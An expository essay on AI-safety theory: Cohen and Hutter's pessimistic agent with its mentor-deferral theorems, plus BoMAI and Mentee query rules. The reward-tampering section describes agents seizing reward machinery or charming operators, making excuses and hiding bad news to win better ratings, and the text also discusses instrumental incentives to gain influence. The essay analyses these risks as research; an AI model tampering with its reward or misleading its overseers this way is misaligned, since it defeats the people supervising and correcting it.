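With a higher pessimism level, the agent would have kept C in its plausible set and stayed on the road. Cohen and Hutter's main safety theorem gives a high enough level, and it applies to any disaster that a program could recognize from the agent's history within set time and memory limits. The designers do not have to describe the disaster, which matters because nobody can define every bad outcome in a complex world. Cohen and Hutter point out that if designers could, they could hard-code the agent to avoid them all.

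### Events and precedents

For this theorem, an event $E$ is a set of finite histories that each end with an action. $E$ *happens* at step $t$ if $h_{<t}a_t$, the history up to and including the action $a_t$, is in $E$. It *has happened* by step $t$ if it happened at step $t$ or earlier, and it is *unprecedented* until it first happens.

Pressing a particular button is an event in this sense. So is taking any action that, given the history, raises the chance of a fire within a year above 1 percent. Most harm comes some time after the action that caused it. To cover such harm, the event has to be the action that makes it likely. A program that recognizes these actions has to forecast their effects, which may take far more computation than recognizing a fire.

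The designers set limits on time and memory in advance, and the agent's hypotheses are all the world-models that a program can simulate within those limits. The true world must be one of them. The event $E$ must be decidable within the same memory limit and, at step $t$, within the time limit divided by $t$. The time limit is divided by $t$ because the proof uses a program that simulates the world and also checks for $E$ at every step, and all these checks together must fit within the limit. If the time limit grows like $t^2$, each check can take time proportional to $t$, which is about how long it takes to read the history once. If the limits allow any polynomial, dividing by $t$ makes no difference, and every event that a program can decide in polynomial time qualifies.

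### The theorem and its proof

Cohen and Hutter call the result the Probably Respecting Precedent theorem. For every event $E$ within the limits there is a constant $c_E > 0$ such that

$$P\bigl[\text{for all } t:\ E \text{ happened before } t,\ \text{or } h_{<t}a_t \notin E,\ \text{or the mentor chose } a_t\bigr] \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)},$$

where the probability is over the life of the agent in the true world $\mu$, and $w(\mu)$ is that world's prior weight. As $\beta$ approaches 1, so does the right-hand side. The words "for all $t$" are inside the brackets, so the bound is on the chance of even one violation in the agent's whole life. It also holds from the first step, whereas the Merging of Top Opinions lemma gives only an asymptotic guarantee.

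The proof uses a copy of the true world, $\mu_E$, in which everything has the same probability as in $\mu$ until $E$ happens, after which the reward is 0 forever. A program can simulate this copy within the limits, so the copy is one of the agent's hypotheses. The constant $c_E$ is the ratio of the two prior weights, $w(\mu_E)/w(\mu)$. Until $E$ happens, the copy and the truth give every observation and reward the same probability, and so Bayes' rule keeps the ratio fixed:

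$$w(\mu_E \mid h_{<t}) = c_E\, w(\mu \mid h_{<t}).$$

The copy stays in the plausible set as long as its posterior weight exceeds $1-\beta$, so it can drop out before $E$ happens only if the true world's weight falls to $(1-\beta)/c_E$ or below. This can happen because a run of misleading observations can temporarily make a false hypothesis look better than the truth. The proof therefore needs to bound the probability that the true world's weight falls this far.

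That limit comes from the reciprocal of the true world's weight, $1/w(\mu \mid h_{<t})$. Suppose the true world produces heads and tails with probability 0.5 each, a rival hypothesis gives heads 0.8 and tails 0.2, and the two start with equal weight. The reciprocal starts at 2. After heads, the weight of the truth is $0.5/1.3$ and the reciprocal is 2.6. After tails, the weight is $0.5/0.7$ and the reciprocal is 1.4. The average of 2.6 and 1.4 is 2, the value it started from. A process whose expected next value always equals its present value is a *martingale*, the mathematical model of a fair game. Cohen and Hutter show that the reciprocal is a martingale for any set of hypotheses and any policy, and then apply an inequality due to Joseph Doob:

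$$P\Bigl[\inf_t\, w(\mu \mid h_{<t}) \le \frac{w(\mu)}{c}\Bigr] \le \frac{1}{c}.$$

The bound works like a limit on share prices. If an investor buys a share and sells it if the price ever reaches $c$ times what it cost, the chance of that sale is at most $1/c$ in a fair game, because otherwise the investor would profit on average. The reciprocal of the true world's weight behaves like the share price, so the chance that the weight ever falls to a hundredth of its prior value is at most 1 percent. The copy would drop out of the plausible set if the weight fell to a fraction $(1-\beta)/(c_E\, w(\mu))$ of its prior value, and this fraction is the failure probability in the theorem.

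Suppose the copy is in the set, and consider any policy whose next action would make $E$ happen for the first time. In the copy, that policy gets no reward from then on, so its worst-case value is 0. If another policy has a positive worst-case value, the agent prefers that one. If none does, every policy has a worst-case value of 0, and the agent's rules require it to let the mentor act. The agent itself does not make $E$ happen in either case.

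This reasoning rules out only the final action. A policy that would lead to $E$ in ten steps still earns reward on the way, even in the copy, so its worst-case value may be positive. An agent may therefore move towards $E$ and stop only when it is one action away.

### How close to 1 the pessimism level must be

To keep the chance of failure to at most 1 percent, the designers need $1-\beta \le 0.01 \cdot c_E \cdot w(\mu)$. Suppose that the prior halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit of its program, that the shortest program for the true world has 100 bits, and that the copy needs 20 more. (A later section explains how $c_E$ depends on the prior.) Then $1-\beta$ can be at most about $7.5 \times 10^{-39}$. Any realistic world would need a far longer program, since 100 bits is only about a dozen characters of text.

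| Weight of the true world, $w(\mu)$ | Constant for the event, $c_E$ | Largest $1-\beta$ for a 1% chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| $2^{-1000}$ | $2^{-20}$ | $8.9 \times 10^{-310}$ |
| $2^{-100}$ | $2^{-20}$ | $7.5 \times 10^{-39}$ |
| 0.5 | $2^{-40}$ | $4.5 \times 10^{-15}$ |
| 0.5 | $2^{-20}$ | $4.8 \times 10^{-9}$ |

Cohen and Hutter consider the factor $w(\mu)$ less of a problem than it appears, because the mentor could choose every action for the first $N$ steps and the agent could then use its posterior as a new prior. If this raises the weight of the true world to 0.5, the requirement relaxes by about 30 orders of magnitude, to $4.8 \times 10^{-9}$.

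Experience cannot improve the other factor, because $c_E$ stays fixed until $E$ happens. The true world may also never reach a weight of 0.5. Every other unprecedented event has a zero-reward copy too, and the mentor's routine provides no evidence against any of these copies. If together they start with three times the true world's weight, that weight can't rise above 0.25 until one of the events happens. Ebtekar and Cohen call the 2020 bound looser than their own, because it depends on the complexity of the world and theirs does not.

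The proof establishes more than the theorem states, because the same $\beta$ covers many events at once, with no need to add up their separate risks. If the true world's weight never falls far enough to remove the copy for $E$, it never falls far enough to remove the copy for any event with an equal or larger constant. The 1 percent is therefore the chance that the agent breaks *any* of these precedents first. Designers can thus protect against a disaster they cannot define, provided they have some idea of how complicated a definition would be. However, no $\beta$ below 1 covers every event, since there are infinitely many events and their constants become arbitrarily small.

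### Two corollaries

Let $E$ be the set of histories that end with an action to which the mentor's policy gives probability zero. The mentor never produces a history in $E$, and the agent is unlikely to produce one before the mentor does, so probably no such history ever occurs. Cohen and Hutter call this corollary "Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do": as $\beta$ approaches 1, so does the probability that the agent never takes an action the mentor would never take. The corollary requires that a program can decide, within the chosen limits, whether the mentor would ever take a given action. Unlike the simple rule of repeating what the mentor did in the same state, it does not require any situation to recur.

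For human mentors, the corollary may be weaker than its name suggests. If a person has even a one-in-a-billion chance of pressing the wrong key, that action has positive probability, so the corollary doesn't cover it. The event's definition also includes the mentor's whole policy. If that makes the copy much more complicated than the true world, $c_E$ will be tiny, and $\beta$ will have to be closer to 1.

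Another corollary concerns instrumental incentives, the reasons an agent may have to acquire money or influence because they help with almost any goal. Cohen and Hutter call an event *possibly instrumentally useful* if some policy could make it happen and still have a positive value at that moment. They prove that, with at least the probability in the theorem, no unprecedented event within the limits is possibly instrumentally useful to the agent when value means worst-case value. They describe the result as fairly trivial, since it restates a step of the main proof. However, it rules out a motive as well as an action, because an agent that expects nothing from $E$ in the worst case has no reason to look for a way around whatever stops it from causing $E$. The corollary does not apply to forms of influence that the mentor already uses, since these are not unprecedented.

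### The coin-flip example

An agent does not always become indistinguishable from its mentor as $\beta$ approaches 1. Cohen and Hutter give an example in which the two remain distinguishable at every $\beta$. There are two actions, heads, which earns a reward of 1, and tails, which earns ½. The mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin, so its policy always has value ¾.

They have also proved that the agent's value must at least match the mentor's in the limit, and half heads is not enough for that. The agent's own choices are not random. If it alternated between tails and heads forever, then at each step where it was about to choose tails its value would be

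$$\frac12 + \frac12 \cdot \frac{\gamma}{1+\gamma},$$

which is about 0.737 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and less than ¾ for every $\gamma$ below 1. Every other fixed sequence with half heads also has moments at which the near future falls short. To avoid them, the agent must choose heads more than half the time in the long run, and Cohen and Hutter prove that it does.

Suppose an observer sees the choices and tries to tell whether they come from a fair coin or from one slightly biased towards heads. If the mentor tossed a fair coin every time, the observer would have only a small chance of ever becoming 99 percent sure of a bias. With the agent's choices, the observer is certain to become that sure eventually, provided the bias being tested for is small enough.

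This result is compatible with the main theorem only if the mentor usually makes the decisive choice. A program can easily recognize when the observer becomes 99 percent sure, and this event has no precedent when the agent starts. The theorem therefore implies that, with $\beta$ close enough to 1, the agent will probably not be the first to cause the event, even though it is certain to happen. When one more heads would convince the observer, the agent either chooses tails or asks the mentor. Eventually the mentor acts at such a moment, and the coin comes up heads.

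So an event that the mentor alone would probably never have caused becomes certain when the mentor works with the agent, and the theorem still holds. The agent's earlier choices bring the history to a point where one ordinary toss is enough to cause the event. A biased sequence of coin tosses is harmless, but the same could happen with any harm that builds up gradually, such as pollution or debt.

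### What the guarantee covers

*Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation* (Cohen, 2023) states that, for any given novel event that a mentor would never cause, a sufficiently pessimistic agent trained with that mentor's help would probably avoid causing it. The shorter claim that the agent is "never less safe than the mentor" is true only with high probability, only for first occurrences of events in a complexity class the designers have chosen, and only when $\beta$ is high enough for those events. It also assumes that the prior gives $\mu$ positive weight, since there is no bound if $w(\mu)$ is zero.

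Once the mentor has made $E$ happen, the theorem no longer protects against $E$. Suppose a mentor drives through a red light once, late at night, and nothing bad follows. The copy in which this brings zero reward forever has made a false prediction and loses all its weight, so the agent may now drive through red lights whenever that seems worthwhile. A very high $\beta$ still gives some protection, because "running a red light for the second time" is a separate event without precedent, as is the third time or the tenth. But each count needs its own description, and the constants become smaller as the counts become harder to describe, so at any fixed $\beta$ the protection eventually runs out. Ebtekar and Cohen's bound for their newer agent treats such repeats explicitly, and it also weakens as the number of occurrences grows.

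The condition that the mentor would never cause the event is also stronger than it looks, because it must hold in the situations where the agent actually hands over control, and the agent's own actions have helped to create those situations. A careful pilot would never crash a plane from level flight, but may be unable to save one that is already in a spin. If every available action would make $E$ happen, the agent asks, the mentor chooses one of them, and $E$ happens without violating the theorem. Ebtekar and Cohen raise the same concern about their own design, noting that each mentor inherits the past actions of other policies. One remedy is to apply the theorem to an earlier event, "entering a state from which $E$ is hard to avoid", but that event may be much harder to compute than $E$.

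In a discussion collected under *All of Michael_Cohen's Comments + Replies*, Rubi J. Hudson objected that such a system is safe only if the mentor knows what is safe. Cohen replied that the mentor does not need access to the ground truth about the universe, and that the possibility of a murderous mentor is not an argument against the design. Cohen is right about the proof, which requires the mentor to avoid causing the disaster but not to be able to recognize it. Hudson's objection still has some force in practice, because the agent hands over control when every option looks potentially disastrous. A mentor who can act safely out of habit in familiar circumstances may need real knowledge to act safely in those situations.

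The protection also doesn't distinguish good novelties from bad ones. In the last row of the table, the designers wanted to block one event whose copy needs 20 extra bits. With $w(\mu) = 0.5$ and $1-\beta = 4.8 \times 10^{-9}$, the plausible set also contains the copy for every other unprecedented event that needs up to 26 extra bits. There may be tens of millions of these events. Some may be disasters, but others may be discoveries or records, and the agent leaves them all to the mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen concede that their agent, too, won't achieve an outcome that requires a level of performance the mentors cannot reach.

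Some of the blocked events are outside the agent's control. "The arrival of step one million" has a short description and no precedent, and it will happen whatever anyone does. In the corresponding copy, all reward stops at that step. If $\beta$ is high enough, every policy scores 0 when the step arrives, so the agent calls the mentor even though only the round number distinguishes this step from others.

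### Reward tampering

A good mentor would never take over the machinery that produces the reward, so the theorem applies to that act. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne explain why an agent might do so. People send a high reward to indicate that something about the world satisfies them, and leave the agent to work out what. The agent may conclude that the sending of the reward itself satisfied them. No observation can refute this, so the agent has an incentive to control the sending.

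In Cohen and Hutter's keyboard example, this ambiguity gives the agent a reason for restraint, as long as the plausible set includes the hypothesis that reward follows the operators' satisfaction. Typing errors count against that hypothesis, but if the agent sees only the reward, a version that allows for occasional slips can stay in the set. If the agent also has a camera pointed at the keyboard, it will notice that the reward follows the keys even when an operator hits the wrong one, and after enough of these slips the satisfaction hypothesis could drop out of the set.

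The main theorem relies on a different hypothesis, under which the reward follows the keys for as long as the operators do the typing and is 0 forever once the agent takes over. This hypothesis is harder to rule out, because typing errors don't count against it and nothing else can unless somebody seizes the keyboard. But it is also more arbitrary. Nothing the agent has seen suggests that reward would stop, whereas the link between reward and satisfaction explains much of what it has seen. The arbitrary hypothesis may therefore start with much less weight, so that only a $\beta$ much closer to 1 would bring it into the plausible set. The theorem may thus need an extreme $\beta$, while the informal argument could work at a moderate one but has no proof.

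Neither argument deals well with tampering that resembles normal behavior. Operators give better ratings to someone who is charming, makes good excuses and leaves out bad news. A human mentor probably does all of these now and then, which makes them precedents, so an agent that does them more skilfully or more often may not break any new precedent.

In a later essay, *Safety cases for Pessimism*, Cohen adapts the informal argument to systems that learn by training. An adversary learns a world-model that gives the agent as little reward as possible while still fitting the data almost as well as the best model available, and the agent trains inside that world-model. If every act of tampering in the training data led to punishment, the most probable explanation may be that only failed attempts get punished, but the adversary can choose a model in which all attempts do. The agent can also try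 tactics that no human has seen, and the adversary's model will punish those too. The essay applies the same reasoning to lying. The argument depends on the adversary having enough leeway to choose the stricter model and being able to find it, and it establishes neither for a real system.

### The objection that a safe agent always defers

In a comment on the online announcement of Cohen and Hutter's paper, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah questioned whether a method that uses no knowledge of human values could rule out all catastrophes and still be useful enough to replace other AI techniques. Shah wrote that if $\beta$ is high enough for people to be confident that the agent is safe, it may end up always deferring to the mentor. Cohen had already acknowledged in the announcement that an agent pessimistic enough to be safe might never become much better than a human.

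Cohen and Hutter prove that, for every $\beta$ below 1, the query probability goes to zero provided that real rewards stay above some fixed positive level, so the agent cannot defer to the mentor forever. But the guarantee is asymptotic, and the agent might defer for longer than anyone is willing to wait. In an online comment, Cohen acknowledged that the agent might need an enormously long training period. An agent that eventually acts alone might also only match its mentor, in which case there would be little reason to prefer it to a system that simply learns to imitate the mentor. Cohen and Hutter say that the key value of their proposal is the prospect of outperforming some mentors, but apart from the coin-flip example they have only informal arguments that the agent will do so.

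One of these arguments starts from an agent with $\beta$ near 0, which acts on the single most probable world-model and should beat humans at most tasks. Unless performance drops suddenly as $\beta$ rises, a more pessimistic agent should still do modestly better than a human. Individual choices can change suddenly, as the agent's choice between the road and the shortcut did at $\beta = 0.95$. Over many choices, these jumps might average out to a gradual decline, though nobody has shown that they do.

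The other argument is the rule of thumb about patterns that people miss even though their own observations make those patterns 99 percent certain. The theorem requires far more certainty than that, 99.9999995 percent even in the table's most favorable case. This difference matters less for patterns that the agent can observe repeatedly. Suppose the agent starts with even odds between a pattern and coincidence, and each observation doubles the odds in favor of the pattern. Seven observations are then enough for 99 percent certainty, 28 for $1-\beta = 4.8 \times 10^{-9}$, and 127 for $1-\beta = 7.5 \times 10^{-39}$. An agent that watches its mentor for a year might easily collect that much evidence about ordinary regularities.

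The more serious obstacle is that the agent never gets some of the evidence it would need. However many times it takes the road, it learns nothing about the shortcut. A very pessimistic agent could still use familiar actions with familiar effects better than its mentor does, like the agent that chooses heads more often. But it could not find a better method that requires a simple step nobody has taken before.

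Cohen's essay suggests several ways to reduce these drawbacks. People can add training data showing that certain actions are harmless, or look for ways to make the bad world-models more complicated, so that less pessimism is enough to exclude them. They can also make the agent pessimistic only about selected questions, such as whether it is telling a lie, and neutral about everything else. This last proposal gives up the theorem's main attraction, which is that designers don't have to specify what they are afraid of.

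The essay argues that if pessimism still hampers the agent too much, the failure is at least graceful rather than catastrophic. That is true as long as the designers accept the hampered agent. If they lower $\beta$ to get more work out of it, the bound on the chance of failure rises in proportion to $1-\beta$. In the last row of the table, raising $1-\beta$ from $4.8 \times 10^{-9}$ to $4.8 \times 10^{-7}$ would raise the bound from 1 percent to 100 percent, so it would no longer guarantee anything.

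## When the agent asks, and how fast the asking declines

The query probability provably tends to zero for BoMAI, Mentee and the pessimistic agent. BoMAI and Mentee ask when they expect to learn a lot from watching the mentor, while the pessimistic agent asks when the mentor might get much more reward than the agent's own plan would in the worst case.

A timetable for queries would be simpler, but it can provide too few queries at rare, instructive steps. Suppose the agent asks with probability $1/t$ at step $t$, and the mentor does something instructive only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The expected number of queries at those steps, over the agent's whole life, is ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1, which is too few to learn anything that involves chance. With probability $1/\sqrt{t}$, the total is still only about 2.4. A slower decline would provide enough queries for this pattern but too few for a rarer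 one. Cohen and colleagues make this point about agents that explore at random, and it applies equally to queries. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent does use a timetable and has a finite-time bound, but the bound allows poor performance at a small share of steps, which could include all the rare, instructive ones.

### BoMAI asks in proportion to what it can learn

BoMAI, short for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, acts in episodes of $m$ steps and tries to maximize only the current episode's reward. Before each episode, it decides at random whether to act itself or let a human mentor choose every action in that episode. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) set the probability of a mentor-led episode according to how much BoMAI expects to learn from it.

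BoMAI is uncertain about the world and about the mentor. Besides its world-models it has a countable class of *mentor-models*, which are policies that the mentor might be following. It updates the weights of the mentor-models only after mentor-led episodes, since only those show what the mentor does. Write $w(\nu,\pi \mid h_{<i})$ for the posterior weight of the pair of world-model $\nu$ and mentor-model $\pi$ before episode $i$. The *expected information gain* is

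$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\nu,\pi} w(\nu,\pi \mid h_{<i+1}) \log \frac{w(\nu,\pi \mid h_{<i+1})}{w(\nu,\pi \mid h_{<i})}\right],$$

where the expectation is over the ways a mentor-led episode might go, according to the agent's current beliefs. The sum inside the brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero if the episode leaves all the weights unchanged. The probability that the mentor leads episode $i$ is then

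$$p_i = \min\{1,\ \eta\, \mathrm{IG}_i\},$$

with a constant $\eta > 0$ that the designers choose.

For example, suppose a mentor-led episode can end in success or failure. One world-model gives success a probability of 0.9, another gives it 0.3, and the two have equal weight. A success would move the weights to 0.75 and 0.25, a gain of 0.19 bits, and a failure would move them to 0.125 and 0.875, a gain of 0.46 bits. The agent thinks success is 60 percent likely, so it expects to gain 0.30 bits. With $\eta = 1$, the mentor leads the episode with probability 0.30. Once the weights have reached 0.99 and 0.01, the expected gain is 0.015 bits, and the query probability falls to 1.5 percent.

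### The Limited Exploration theorem

Cohen and colleagues prove that the squares of these probabilities have a finite expected sum:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} p_i^2\right] \le \frac{\eta\, \mathrm{Ent}(w)}{w(\pi^m)\, w(\mu)}.$$

Here $w(\pi^m)$ and $w(\mu)$ are the prior weights of the true mentor policy and the true world. $\mathrm{Ent}(w)$ is the entropy of the prior over pairs, the average of $\log(1/w)$ weighted by $w$. It measures how uncertain the agent is at the start. An agent that gives equal weight to 1,024 pairs starts with 10 bits of entropy.

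The proof bounds each squared probability $p_i^2$ by $\eta$ times the information the agent expects to gain from episode $i$. By definition $p_i \le \eta\, \mathrm{IG}_i$, so $p_i^2 \le \eta\, p_i\, \mathrm{IG}_i$. The mentor leads the episode with probability $p_i$, and the agent then expects to gain $\mathrm{IG}_i$. If the agent leads, its expected gain is at least zero. So $p_i\,\mathrm{IG}_i$ is at most the information the agent expects to gain from the episode before it has decided who will lead.

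These expected gains have a finite sum. For any one pair, let $w_i$ be its weight before episode $i$. Its contributions over the first $N$ episodes add up to $\log(w_1/w_0) + \log(w_2/w_1) + \dots + \log(w_N/w_{N-1})$. The intermediate weights cancel, leaving $\log(w_N/w_0)$, which is at most $\log(1/w_0)$ because no weight exceeds 1. Averaging this limit over all pairs by prior weight gives the entropy of the prior, so the agent's total expected gain is at most its initial uncertainty.

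So far the expectation averages over every pair of mentor policy and environment the agent considers possible. The true pair has weight $w(\pi^m)\,w(\mu)$ in that average. No term is negative, so the true pair's term cannot exceed the total of $\eta\,\mathrm{Ent}(w)$. Dividing by the true pair's weight gives the bound in the theorem.

With 32 equally weighted world-models, 32 equally weighted mentor-models and $\eta = 1$, the bound is $10 \cdot 1024 = 10{,}240$. Each episode in which the mentor has at least an even chance of leading adds at least ¼ to the sum, so the expected number of such episodes is at most 40,960. The bound also limits the total number of queries, because by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the mentor leads at most $\sqrt{10{,}240 \cdot N}$ of the first $N$ episodes on average. This is at most about 10 percent of the first million episodes and 1 percent of the first hundred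 million.

For realistic hypotheses, the denominator makes these limits very weak. If the shortest programs for the world and for the mentor are 100 bits each, and each bit halves the weight, the bound contains a factor of $2^{200}$, or about $1.6 \times 10^{60}$. It then puts no useful limit on the number of queries until the agent has had more than $10^{60}$ episodes. Cohen and colleagues write that the query probability goes "rapidly" to zero, which fairly describes the long-run trend but doesn't indicate how long a mentor should remain available.

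The prior must also have finite entropy, which some priors don't. If the $n$th hypothesis has weight proportional to $1/(n (\log n)^2)$, the weights have a finite sum but infinite entropy. The universal prior also has infinite entropy, because it gives every hypothesis at least a fixed fraction of the weight that any such computable prior gives it. BoMAI and Mentee need a prior whose weights shrink slightly faster than $1/(n (\log n)^2)$.

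### Spikes and endless queries

Cohen and colleagues summarize the theorem by writing that the expected query probability "essentially" falls faster than $1/\sqrt{i}$. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019), the original paper on BoMAI, makes the same statement about the query probability itself, with probability 1. The word "essentially" is necessary in both because the query probability may decline unevenly. If it declined steadily, a finite sum of squares would eventually force it below any fixed multiple of $1/\sqrt{i}$.

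For instance, the query probability could be $1/k$ at episode $2^k$ and zero in between. The squares of these probabilities add up to about 1.6. At episode 1,048,576 ($2^{20}$), the agent would still ask with probability 5 percent, about fifty times $1/\sqrt{i}$. Such spikes would be useful when the agent meets a new kind of task after a long routine, because it suddenly has more to learn.

The theorem also permits infinitely many queries. If the query probability in episode $i$ is $1/i$, starting from episode 1, the squares of the probabilities again add up to about 1.6, but the sum of the probabilities is infinite. On average, the mentor leads about 14 of the first million episodes and about 28 of the first trillion, and this average count grows without limit.

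A simple case shows where the square root comes from. Cohen and colleagues, in their paper on Mentee, consider an agent that starts with a uniform prior over an unknown probability of success. After $n$ trials, the information it expects from one more is roughly proportional to $1/n$. If only queries provide trials and the query probability is $1/n$, then after $i$ episodes the agent will have made about $\sqrt{2i}$ queries, and its query probability will be about $1/\sqrt{2i}$. A uniform prior over a continuous range has infinite entropy, because the agent can learn further decimal places forever. A finite-entropy prior leaves less to learn, so the query probability declines essentially faster than $1/\sqrt{i}$.

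### How BoMAI comes to match its mentor

An agent could make its query probability vanish by simply never asking. Cohen and colleagues also prove that BoMAI's rule makes it ask enough. In the limit, with probability 1, the reward it expects in an episode is at least what the mentor would get:

$$\liminf_{i\to\infty}\; V^{\pi^B}_{\mu}(h_{<i}) - V^{\pi^m}_{\mu}(h_{<i}) \ge 0,$$

where $\pi^B$ is BoMAI's overall behavior and value means expected reward for the rest of the episode. The theorem needs prior support for both the world and the mentor.

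When BoMAI acts for itself, it follows the plan that is best in its single most probable world-model. Suppose this world-model is wrong about the mentor, in that it misstates the probability of some possible mentor-led episode by $\varepsilon$ or more. Such an episode would then be informative. Cohen and colleagues show that the expected information gain must be at least

$$\tfrac12\, z^3\, \varepsilon\, \bigl(1-\sqrt{1-\varepsilon}\bigr)^2,$$

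where $z$ is the lowest weight that the true pair ever has. With probability 1, $z$ is greater than zero. If errors of this size went on forever, the query probability would exceed a fixed positive level infinitely often, which contradicts the finite sum of squares. The most probable world-model therefore becomes accurate about what happens when the mentor leads. An earlier result of Hutter's implies that it also becomes accurate about what happens when the agent leads. In that world-model the agent's plan is at least as good as the mentor's policy, because the agent chose the best plan there is. Since both estimates approach the truth, the same ordering holds in the real world in the limit.

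The inequality is a weak practical check on accuracy. With $z = 0.5$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\eta = 1$, an error of ten percentage points guarantees a query probability of only 0.0016 percent. The agent also does not know $z$, so it cannot use its expected information gain to work out how wrong it might still be.

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a reader might be unimpressed by an artificial general intelligence that contains a human. They answer that one mentor could in principle serve many copies of BoMAI, because each copy asks less and less. Designers who are satisfied with the agent's performance could also dismiss the mentor and give up the guarantee of further improvement. Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to earn far more reward than any human, because it would notice patterns that people miss, though their theorem shows only that it matches the mentor. They suggest that if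 an operator supplied enough data on cancer, BoMAI could propose groundbreaking research even if its mentor knew little about the disease.

### Mentee decides how long to hand over

BoMAI's episodes fix how long each query lasts. Mentee has no episodes and its objective includes all future rewards, so it has to consider bursts of mentoring of every length. Cohen and colleagues took the form of Mentee's rule for querying from Inq, the agent defined in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019). Inq explores by following the policy it expects to be most informative, whereas Mentee leaves exploration to its mentor.

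Let $G_m(s)$ be the information that Mentee, at step $s$, expects to gain if the mentor takes the next $m$ steps. The probability that the mentor chooses the action at step $t$ is

$$p_t = \sum_{m=1}^{\infty}\; \sum_{k=0}^{\min(m-1,\,t)} \frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}\, \min\Bigl\{1,\ \frac{\eta}{m}\, G_m(t-k)\Bigr\}.$$

The sum over $m$ covers every length of burst, with less weight on longer ones. Single steps can contribute at most ½ to the probability, two-step bursts ⅙ and three-step bursts 1⁄12, and the contributions for all lengths add up to at most 1. The sum over $k$ covers recent steps, so if a burst of $m$ steps looked informative at some step, it raises the query probability at that step and at the $m-1$ steps after it. Mentee makes a new random decision at each step instead of committing to a whole burst, but the terms for earlier steps make it more likely that the mentor will complete a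 burst it has begun.

The authors call the question of when to defer "a surprisingly delicate design choice". A corridor three steps long shows one of the difficulties. Mentee starts at the entrance and is sure that the mentor would walk to the far end. An observation there would provide 1 bit of information by settling a question on which Mentee is evenly divided, and there is nothing else to learn. An agent that considered only the next step would expect to learn nothing from a query, so it would never ask. With $\eta = 1$, Mentee asks at the entrance with probability 1.5 percent. If the mentor takes that step, the query probability rises to 7.3 percent at the next one and 63 percent at the last. The chance that the mentor walks the whole corridor on this attempt is about 1 in 1,400. Considering bursts of any one fixed length would not solve the problem, because the useful observation could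 be at the end of a longer corridor. The rule has to consider bursts of every length and still let the total query probability fall to zero.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of Mentee asking its mentor falls to zero with probability 1, and that Mentee's value at least matches the mentor's in the limit. As with BoMAI, the proof requires prior support and priors with finite entropy. It also requires a fixed upper limit on the agent's effective horizon, so that some finite burst length covers nearly all the discounted reward.

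The proof again relies on the limited information there is to gain. If the term for bursts of $m$ steps is at least $\varepsilon$ at some step, the mentor will take all of the next $m$ steps with probability at least $\varepsilon^m$, and the agent will then gain the information it expected. This cannot happen infinitely often. But the resulting limit on the query probability is weaker than BoMAI's, because it applies to the $(m+1)$th power of each term instead of the square. For ten-step bursts, the sum of the eleventh powers can be finite even if the term declines only in proportion to $t^{-0.1}$, which would leave it at a quarter of its original size after a million steps. The query probability includes terms for every $m$, so the proof gives no single rate for the total.

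The paper also tests an approximate version of Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid with walls, reward dispensers and traps. A dispenser paid a reward of 1 with probability 0.75, and a trap gave −30 at every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than its mentor and more than agents that explored by Thompson sampling, BayesExp or Inq, which kept exploring until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred at 6.7 percent of steps, and the paper reports that its query probability declined slowly. The mentor tended to lead Mentee away from the dispensers, and Mentee's approximate planner was slow to find the way back. The test favored Mentee because the mentor knew where all the traps were and its actual policy was among Mentee's hypotheses.

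### The pessimistic agent compares what it might earn

BoMAI and Mentee may ask just to learn habits of the mentor that have no effect on reward. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent asks only if the mentor might earn more than the agent's own plan, or if the agent has no plan with a positive worst-case value.

At each step, the agent draws a mentor-model $\hat\pi_t$ and a world-model $\hat\nu_t$ at random according to their posterior weights. It calculates the value $X_t = V^{\hat\pi_t}_{\hat\nu_t}(h_{<t})$ that the mentor would achieve if both were true. It compares this with $Y_t$, the worst-case value of its own best plan. It also draws a positive random number $Z_t$, the noise, and asks the mentor if

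$$X_t > Y_t + Z_t \quad \text{or} \quad Y_t = 0.$$

The pessimistic agent borrows the draw from Thompson sampling but uses it only to decide whether to ask the mentor, not to choose its own actions.

The road and shortcut example applies here too, with $\beta = 0.96$. The agent plans to take the road, so $Y_t = 0.6$. Suppose half of the posterior weight is on a mentor-model in which the mentor always takes the shortcut, and half is on one in which the mentor always takes the road. The noise is uniform on $(0, 2]$, so the chance that it is below any margin up to 2 is half that margin.

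| Drawn mentor-model and world-model | Probability of the draw | Margin over 0.6 | Chance that the noise is below the margin | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut, A | 0.400 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.0600 |
| Shortcut, B | 0.075 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.0075 |
| Shortcut, C | 0.025 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Road, any | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The query probability is the sum of the contributions, 0.0675, so the agent asks about once in every 15 such decisions. If the mentor then takes the road, the mentor-model that favors the shortcut loses all its weight. The agent stays on the road, matching its mentor, and never asks about the shortcut again, even if the shortcut is better.

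If the mentor takes the shortcut and earns a good reward, the agent also starts taking the shortcut, which has a worst-case value of 0.8. Under world-model A, which now has a weight of about 0.84, the shortcut is worth 0.9, so the agent still asks with probability 0.042. These queries waste the mentor's time, because the mentor would do what the agent is about to do anyway. They die out as the agent's own trips show whether A or B is right.

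The noise must have a positive chance of being smaller than any positive margin, so that the agent never entirely ignores a possible improvement. It must also have a positive chance of exceeding 1, the largest possible difference between two values. This ensures that the agent sometimes acts for itself, even when a query looks very attractive, and learns the consequences of its own policy. With uniform noise on $(0, 2]$, the query probability is never above ½ unless $Y_t = 0$.

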